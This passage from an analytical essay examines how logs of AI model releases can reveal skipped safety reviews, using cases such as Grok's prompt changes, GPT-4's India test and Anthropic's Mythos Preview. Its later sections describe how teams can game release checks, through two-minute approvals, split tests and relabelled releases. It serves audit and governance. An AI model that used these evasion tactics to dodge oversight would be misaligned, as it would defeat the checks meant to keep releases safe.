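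Some release rules do not appear in the policy document. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy page, updated two days later, still listed version 3.4 as current. A normative model based only on that version would not flag a general release that broke the pause.

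Pipelines change even faster than policies. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3.4 million versions of the files that define automated pipelines, from over 49,000 public repositories. In an average week, developers changed 7.3% of these files. At that rate, a company with 20 pipeline files would edit one or two every week.

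In the public projects that Rostami Mazrae and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of the edits to pipeline definitions contained only a single change, and most concerned what a task does or how it is configured. An AI developer may control its release pipeline more tightly than these projects do. But an edit of that size could lower the score that a safety evaluation must reach without changing the evaluation's name. The trace would still show "evaluation passed", so the analyst needs the pipeline definition that was in force for each run, as in the digital twin that Samoud and colleagues built.

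*On the GitHub Actions Language* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Decan and Mens, 2026) found that the number of elements in GitHub Actions workflow files increased two- to threefold over six years. Larger files were associated with more failed runs and longer repairs. The paper did not study how teams release software while a pipeline is broken, but that is when engineers have most reason to use a manual route. A cluster of deviations during an outage might be legitimate workarounds, but it might also include a release that would not have passed the safety gate.

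### Authorised exceptions and emergency releases

An exception that the policy allows is not a bypass, even if the trace looks the same. Under the April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI's leadership can authorise a release against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Some people would find such a release more troubling than a forgotten ticket, but their concern would be with the policy or the leaders' judgement. The analyst should report these releases separately so that they aren't counted among those that passed.

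Developers can make exceptions easier to check by recording each one in a fixed form that names the gate it waives, the exact artifact, the people who may use it, the approver and an expiry date. Suppose a governance body lets 50 trusted testers use a model before its capability assessment is complete. If the feature-flag history shows that 5,000 people had access, the exception covered only the 50 testers, and the rest of the release bypassed the gate.

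An exception filed two days after the deployment may be an honest record of an approval given by phone, or it may be an attempt to justify the deployment afterwards. The analyst needs other evidence to tell which. The number of exceptions also matters. If 30 of the 40 releases used one, each may have been valid, but most releases are no longer going through the gate.

Emergencies are the hardest case because waiting for the usual gate can itself be dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for responding rapidly to newly discovered jailbreaks. The company would start patching its defences and, if a patch could not be applied immediately, could adjust the model's prompting to reinforce safety constraints. A person would review edge cases. The plans did not specify which release steps an emergency change could skip.

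An engineer who makes an emergency change may leave a trace that shows a deployment and no review, even though the change made users safer. Someone who called an ordinary change urgent to avoid a delay could leave the same trace. To tell the two apart, the analyst can check whether an incident began before the change, whether the change was limited to what was needed to contain the incident, and whether the promised review happened afterwards. An emergency prompt change that also adds a product feature, for example, deserves some suspicion.

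### What to record about each alarm

Whoever investigates an alarm should write down enough for another person to check the decision. For release R-17, with its missing review and late sign-off, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for R-17 |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Digest of the weights, with the prompt and filter versions |
| Rule | Review and sign-off before outside access, under the policy in force on 12 March |
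| Deviations | No review record, and a sign-off recorded 30.5 hours after deployment |
| Explanation | The safety officer says both happened in a meeting on 11 March |
| Evidence | A calendar entry, and minutes that mention the approval but not the evaluation results |
| Verdict | Sign-off given in time but recorded late. Review unresolved |
| Decided by | A reviewer outside the release team |
| Next step | Ask the other attendees which results they saw |

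The conclusions about the two deviations differ, which is a good reason to investigate each gate separately. The minutes support the officer's account of the sign-off, but they do not show that anyone reviewed the evaluations. The attendees could have approved the model without reviewing them.

The possible verdicts should include "breach without bypass". This would fit the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. The company said the delay gave its teams time to improve how they drew out the model's capabilities, which led to better evaluations. It then clarified how it defined the interval between evaluations and extended it from three months to six. Although this is the company's own account, the delay is a plausible example of a real deviation that may have done more good than harm. Listing it as a bypass or deleting it would be misleading.

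Anthropic's current procedure for staff reports of noncompliance is a reasonable model for handling deviations found in logs after the verdict. The company commits to investigate each report promptly, correct any substantiated problem, and document its findings. The Board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and is told promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member. Log alarms need a similar safeguard, since many will concern the officer's own sign-offs.

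Dismissed reports are worth including because a board can then ask why investigators cleared so many. Unresolved alarms should have their own line. Suppose investigators review the 46 filtered alarms, confirm 7 bypasses, clear 33 releases and cannot settle the other 6. Between 15% and 28% of the alarms were then real, but a report that counted the unresolved ones as harmless would give only the 15% figure.

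## Would known release failures have shown in the logs?

Even a developer that resolves every alarm won't know how many bypasses raised no alarm. A rough way to check is to take releases that went wrong publicly, or that insiders say went wrong, and work out what records they would have left. None of the companies has published its logs for these cases, so any claim about what their systems recorded has to be inferred from ordinary practice and the companies' own statements.

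The sample is also biased because it includes only cases that somebody noticed. These cases can show where log checks fail, but not how many unnoticed bypasses such checks would find.

### Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Newsday (2025), it did so in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. The company admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

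The company therefore identified the gate and conceded the bypass, though it did not explain who made the change or how. The time it gave suggests that some system recorded the edit, probably a code repository or the configuration service that supplies the prompt. A proper review would normally have left an approval in the same repository. The matching rule is that every prompt change needs an earlier approval of the same text:

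G(prompt change → O(approval, same text))

The 14 May prompt change would have broken this rule, and a streaming check could have raised the alarm within minutes, but only if the log recorded changes to the live prompt. If the log started from review requests and the employee edited the live prompt directly, the analyst would have had no case to check.

xAI gave the time as "PST", although California was on daylight time in May. Read literally, that puts the change at 4:15 local time. An hour's error makes no difference when the review is missing altogether, but it could reverse the order of an approval and a deployment made on the same morning.

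xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock and extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Two months later, lawmakers were still asking the company which checks it had introduced, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

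An earlier change to Grok's prompt, in February 2025, is harder to classify. Users discovered an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

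VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, then asked on X whether people could really change the prompt without review. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If so, the repository presumably holds an approval dated before the release, and the release would pass every rule about the order of steps. If nobody reviewed the change, there would be no approval, and the release would fail the rule that approval must come first.

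Babuschkin's words fit both versions, since an engineer can send a change through routine code review without asking a manager whether it is a good idea. eWeek's paraphrase is weak evidence that a review took place and missed the problem. Someone with access to the repository could probably settle the question in a few minutes.

Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt and had spotted the problem. This is a fair argument for publishing prompts, but users spotted the problem only after the release, and the code review was supposed to happen before it.

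### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

In March 2022, OpenAI described risk analysis before deployment as its standard practice. That year, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Lawmakers described the test in a U.S. Senate (2024) letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, citing The New York Times. Microsoft first denied the test, then confirmed it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pressed the company.

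Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises a later investigation by The New Yorker. It describes the board as a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, and reports that Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. It dates Microsoft's admission to April 2026, which is probably a mistake, because the lawmakers cited the admission in August 2024.

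The records were probably split between two companies. OpenAI's systems would have recorded the model version and when Microsoft received it. Bing's experiment system would have recorded which users in India got the model, and when. The joint board's minutes would have contained no approval. An analyst with only OpenAI's log would see that the model went to a partner but would see no deployment, so a rule triggered by deployment would pass only because nothing had triggered it.

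The analyst could instead use the hand-over to the partner as the trigger. That would flag the Indian test, but also most legitimate hand-overs, because the board has nothing to review until the partner has used the model to build a product. A better option is a contract that requires the partner to send the developer a signed record whenever a new group of users gets the model. A partner might still not send one, but it would then be breaking a contract as well as ignoring advice.

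OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. Madhyamam Online reports that one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls the test one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman briefly in 2023. It remains unclear who at OpenAI knew and when, because Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that nobody told its leadership at the time.

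A second dispute concerns what the joint board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts. According to the excerpt, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

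Toner has also accused Altman more broadly of misrepresenting events to the directors. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on those remarks (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). In 2026, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI used her testimony on his behalf to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI's general reply is that the lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

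Whether the log would show the missing approvals depends on what it treats as a case. If the joint board's records had a single entry, "GPT-4 enhancements: approved", all three enhancements would look approved. An object-centric log would link the approval to one enhancement and show none for the other two. If the board recorded a separate decision for each enhancement, its minutes alone would show how many it approved.

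The minutes would not show why Altman gave a different number. He might have misunderstood the decision or relied on old information. The mismatch also doesn't prove a bypass, because that would require one of the unapproved enhancements to have reached users. But directors who could look up the joint board's decisions themselves would not have needed anyone's summary. This modest use of release records doesn't require process-mining software.

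### A review that supposedly did not apply

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn video testimony that the court in Musk's lawsuit saw in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

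AI Directory, which like Harrison Dupré relies on The Verge's report, adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. Murati testified under oath, but hers is only one person's account, and a misunderstanding between Altman and the lawyers could also explain the mismatch.

The review took place, so there was no bypass, and the model's trace would presumably look normal. Conformance checking can't find this sort of near miss. Someone seems to have claimed in conversation that the model was exempt, and the later review would have filled the only gap that claim might have left in the log. A company that wants to know how often people try to avoid a gate has to ask its staff.

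If Murati had not checked, the result would have depended on how the analyst had modelled exemptions. OpenAI had indicated that the board would approve deployments "above a certain capability threshold". In 2024, the lawmakers who wrote to Altman asked what the threshold was. An analyst who didn't know it either could not tell whether a missing review was a deviation. A workable rule would require one of two records:

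G(deploy → O(board review, same model) or O(exemption from legal, same model))

By Murati's account, the lawyers had granted no exemption, so the release would have failed the rule, and an investigator would eventually have asked Kwon the same question she did. The rule depends on control over who can create an exemption. If any manager could tick a "board review not required" box on the release form, the release would have passed.

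The lawmakers had also asked OpenAI for a flowchart of its safety review, including who could veto a release and when someone could overrule them, and for a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols. An analyst would need something close to that flowchart to build the normative model, and could then use the company's logs to check whether the list was complete.

### When did Claude Mythos Preview become public?

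On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and published an analysis of its risks. Version 3.0 of the company's scaling policy required such an analysis "when we publicly deploy a model" that it considers significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. According to Anthropic's documents, Mythos Preview was significantly more capable, and many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

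*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably violated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic appears to have treated access for a limited group, including more than 40 additional organisations, as a public deployment. The post finds no principled reason not to count the earlier access given to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft.

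A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means members of the public can use the model. On that reading, the requirement never applied and Anthropic published the analysis voluntarily. Anthropic did limit the model to partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme instead of making it generally available.

In its system card, the document that describes the model and its tests, Anthropic paraphrases the policy's requirement as applying "if we release a model", without the word "publicly". This is slight evidence against the commenter's reading. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have copied that paragraph from an earlier card or written it when it still planned a general release.

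The relevant events were probably logged. Anthropic must have given each partner some form of access, and the system that controls accounts would normally record when. The publication time is easy to establish, so an analyst could calculate the gap between first outside access and publication. If partner access counts as public, the events are in the wrong order by several weeks; otherwise, the rule is never activated and passes vacuously.

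The post's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a misaligned model could do a great deal of damage inside a company that runs much of the world's software, although the commenter's is closer to the word "public". Someone has to choose the definition, because the log can supply only the dates.

Anthropic had 30 days to publish a risk analysis of an internal model, starting when it determined that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It deployed Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published the analysis 42 days later. If Anthropic had made that determination on the first day, the deadline would have been 25 March, but it may never have made the determination.

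Anthropic put the risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, another of the company's models, whether this meant the rule applied to Mythos Preview. Opus's response was that there was a strong case that it did, but the author thought the answer was unclear. Both views were based on the same documents, so two analysts turning the policy into a normative model could easily disagree as well.

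The wording also changed during those weeks. Version 3.1, published on 2 April, compared an internal model's risks with those of models in an earlier Risk Report instead of the company's public models. A normative model based on the April text would have applied the wrong comparison to the February deployment.

By contrast, the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024 are easy to check. The policy had a fixed interval of three months, and the evaluation jobs probably left completion times:

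G(evaluation finished → F₃ₘ next evaluation finished)

F₃ₘ means "within the next three months". The case should be the model rather than the release, because the deadline can pass while no release is under way. A live check would have raised an alarm as soon as the deadline passed. This example comes from Anthropic's own review, so the company had records good enough to calculate the delay.

### The cases sorted by trace

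The cases fall into six kinds of trace. The last two columns show whether enforcement or human review would probably have done better.

| Trace | Case | Log check | Block in the pipeline | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Grok, May 2025 | Would flag it if the log covers the live prompt | Would stop it unless the employee could override the block | Would probably find it, but only afterwards |
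| Missing event | The two GPT-4 enhancements without approval | Would flag them if they shipped and each needed its own approval record | Would stop them if each had its own gate | Toner found the mismatch |
| Wrong order | Mythos Preview, if partner access counts as public | Would flag it once someone defines "public" | Could withhold partner access until publication, under the same definition | Could weigh the definitions, but reviewers might disagree |
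| Late event | Anthropic's 2024 evaluations | Would flag it | Could hold up later releases, but not prevent the delay | Anthropic's own review found it |
| Event in another organisation's log | GPT-4 in India | Would miss it without Microsoft's records | Would stop it only if Microsoft's servers enforced the rule | McCauley heard about it informally |
| No event, because someone declared the gate inapplicable | The model in Murati's testimony, if the review had not gone ahead | Would flag it if the rule required a written exemption | Would stop it if only the lawyers could sign the exemption | Murati found the problem by asking Kwon |
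| Event present but empty | Grok, February 2025, on eWeek's account | Would miss it | Would let it through | Could find it by reading the change |

The February change is listed under "present but empty" based on eWeek's account. If nobody reviewed it, it belongs with the May change. The table includes the GPT-4 enhancements on the assumption that they reached users, which is uncertain.

The way these cases were discovered favours human review. Users noticed Grok's behaviour, a former employee and reporters exposed the Indian test, and outside readers raised the question about Mythos Preview. No public account describes an automated check of release records finding any of them. This may be partly because companies have little reason to announce a bypass that their own software catches.

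### Routes and uses outside the log

Another Grok failure shows how a release can avoid a check on the prompt without anyone editing the prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into the chatbot. The update brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI described this effect as unintended, so the case may not have involved a bypass.

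A rule triggered by edits to the prompt file would not have been activated that night, and neither would a block placed only on that file. It is more reliable to record a hash of all the fixed instructions that the server actually sends to the model, excluding the user's text, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. The first request after the update would then have produced a mismatch.

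Publishing prompts has a similar weakness. After the May incident, xAI began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change. Outsiders can read the posted prompt but can't be sure the server is using it. An auditor with access to both the posted prompt and the one on the server could compare their hashes.

Logs often miss internal use too. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other agentic work while it was unavailable to the public. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report covered two internal models, and that Anthropic did not expect to deploy one of them widely even among its own staff. A log that starts with public releases would contain no record of such a model.

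Anthropic has since added a 24-hour alignment review before broader internal use of a model as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This gate is fairly easy to check, because access records would probably show when the first few employees got a model and when many more did. The analyst can look for a completed review between the two.

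The word "broader" is difficult to apply when access grows gradually. If a team adds ten colleagues a day for a month, no single step looks like a wider deployment, but 300 people have access by the end. The rule should therefore apply to the total number of users, with a limit that the developer sets in advance. Enforcement would handle this well if every internal server checked the limit. Human reviewers would depend on someone reporting the extra users, perhaps through the company's channel for raising concerns.

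### Deciding that a gate does not apply

Before a company applies a gate, someone has to decide whether the release falls under it. OpenAI's deployment safety board had a capability threshold, and Anthropic had to determine whether Mythos Preview was in scope. If nobody makes or records that decision, the log contains no review and no explanation for its absence, and a rule that checks only what follows the decision will find no violation.

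The simplest remedy is to require a scoping decision for every new model before its first use, even when the answer is obviously that no gate applies:

G(first internal use → O(scoping decision, same model))

This makes a missing decision count as a deviation. The LessWrong author similarly suggests that Anthropic should determine whether a model is in scope before deploying it internally.

The record of a scoping decision should give the model, the policy version, the decision, the reasons and the person responsible. An analyst can check that these fields exist, and a pipeline can block a model without them, but neither check shows whether the decision was right. If a developer released forty models in a year and decided that the gate did not apply to five of them, reviewers could easily read all five decisions. They would probably learn more from those than from five of the releases that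 went through the gate.

Reviewers can also compare decisions. Suppose a company treats a release to 40 outside organisations as public in April, then treats one to 60 as private in September. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, but the difference needs an explanation. Process mining can help by listing every scoping decision next to the number of people who got access.

### Approvals without real review

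A release can leave a complete trace even if its safety review was poor. In their 2024 letter to Altman, the lawmakers quoted a former OpenAI employee who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work on GPT-4o, done to meet a shipping date. Even if that description is accurate, OpenAI's logs might contain every required test and approval in the right order.

Logs can offer a few hints. An analyst can compare how long a review took with how long similar ones usually take. Document systems may also record who opened a file, which allows a stricter rule:

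G(approval → O(opened the results, same person))

An officer who approved a model without opening the results probably did not study them, although a colleague might have presented them on a screen. Even an officer who opened them may have closed the file ten seconds later. This rule is best used to choose which approvals to investigate.

An internal audit team could test reviewers more directly by submitting ordinary-looking prompt changes that each contain a serious fault, such as an instruction that disables a safety filter, and seeing whether reviewers catch them. The pipeline must keep these planted changes from reaching users, whatever the reviewers decide. A reviewer who misses half of such faults has only about a 3% chance of catching all five in a test of five, so even a small test can expose a careless process.

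Planted faults work less well for major model releases, because there are few such releases and convincing fake evaluation results would take a lot of work to produce. Reviewers have to rely on reruns and interviews instead.

### Learning to satisfy the check

Auditors hope that employees will follow the rules more carefully if they know the logs are analyzed, but employees may also learn what the software looks for. If it flags releases with no review, a busy team can open a review ticket and close it two minutes later.

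Suppose teams properly reviewed 80 of a company's 100 releases and skipped the review on the other 20. Under the five-step policy, token-replay fitness for the whole log would be 0.966. The company then introduces the check, and the next year's 100 releases all have a review on record, but 20 of those reviews are two-minute approvals. Fitness rises to 1 and the list of deviations is empty, although teams still properly reviewed only 80 releases.

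An analyst who keeps the earlier logs could see the change in the durations, as a new cluster of very short reviews that began in the month the company announced the check. The cluster might have an innocent cause, such as a better review form, so the next step is to talk to the people who closed those tickets. Staff could make the durations look normal again by leaving tickets open for three days without reading anything.

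A developer can slow this down by publishing the rules but not every test it runs on the log. Staff have a right to know what the policy requires of them, but they don't need to know that this quarter's analysis will compare review times or look for scoping decisions copied from an earlier release. Random reviews of releases with perfect traces also help, because these will include releases from teams that have learned to pass the software's checks.

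Teams can also game a check by changing what counts as a release. If a gate applies to a new model but not to an update, a team has a reason to call its next model an update. If the gate applies above 1,000 users, a team might run two tests with 900 users each. Starting the log from the files and prompts that users received makes both tricks easier to spot. Two tests of the same digest would appear together, with a combined 1,800 users.

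Senior managers can also loosen the rule. A commenter on the Mythos Preview post accused Anthropic of implying commitments and later claiming it had technically never made them. The complaint is hard to verify in general, and there is no evidence that Anthropic changed its policy's wording in April to avoid a violation. But any company that writes its own gates could reword them for that purpose, and a checker using the new wording would correctly report that every release complied. A reviewer who compared the old and new versions could see what had changed and ask the company why.
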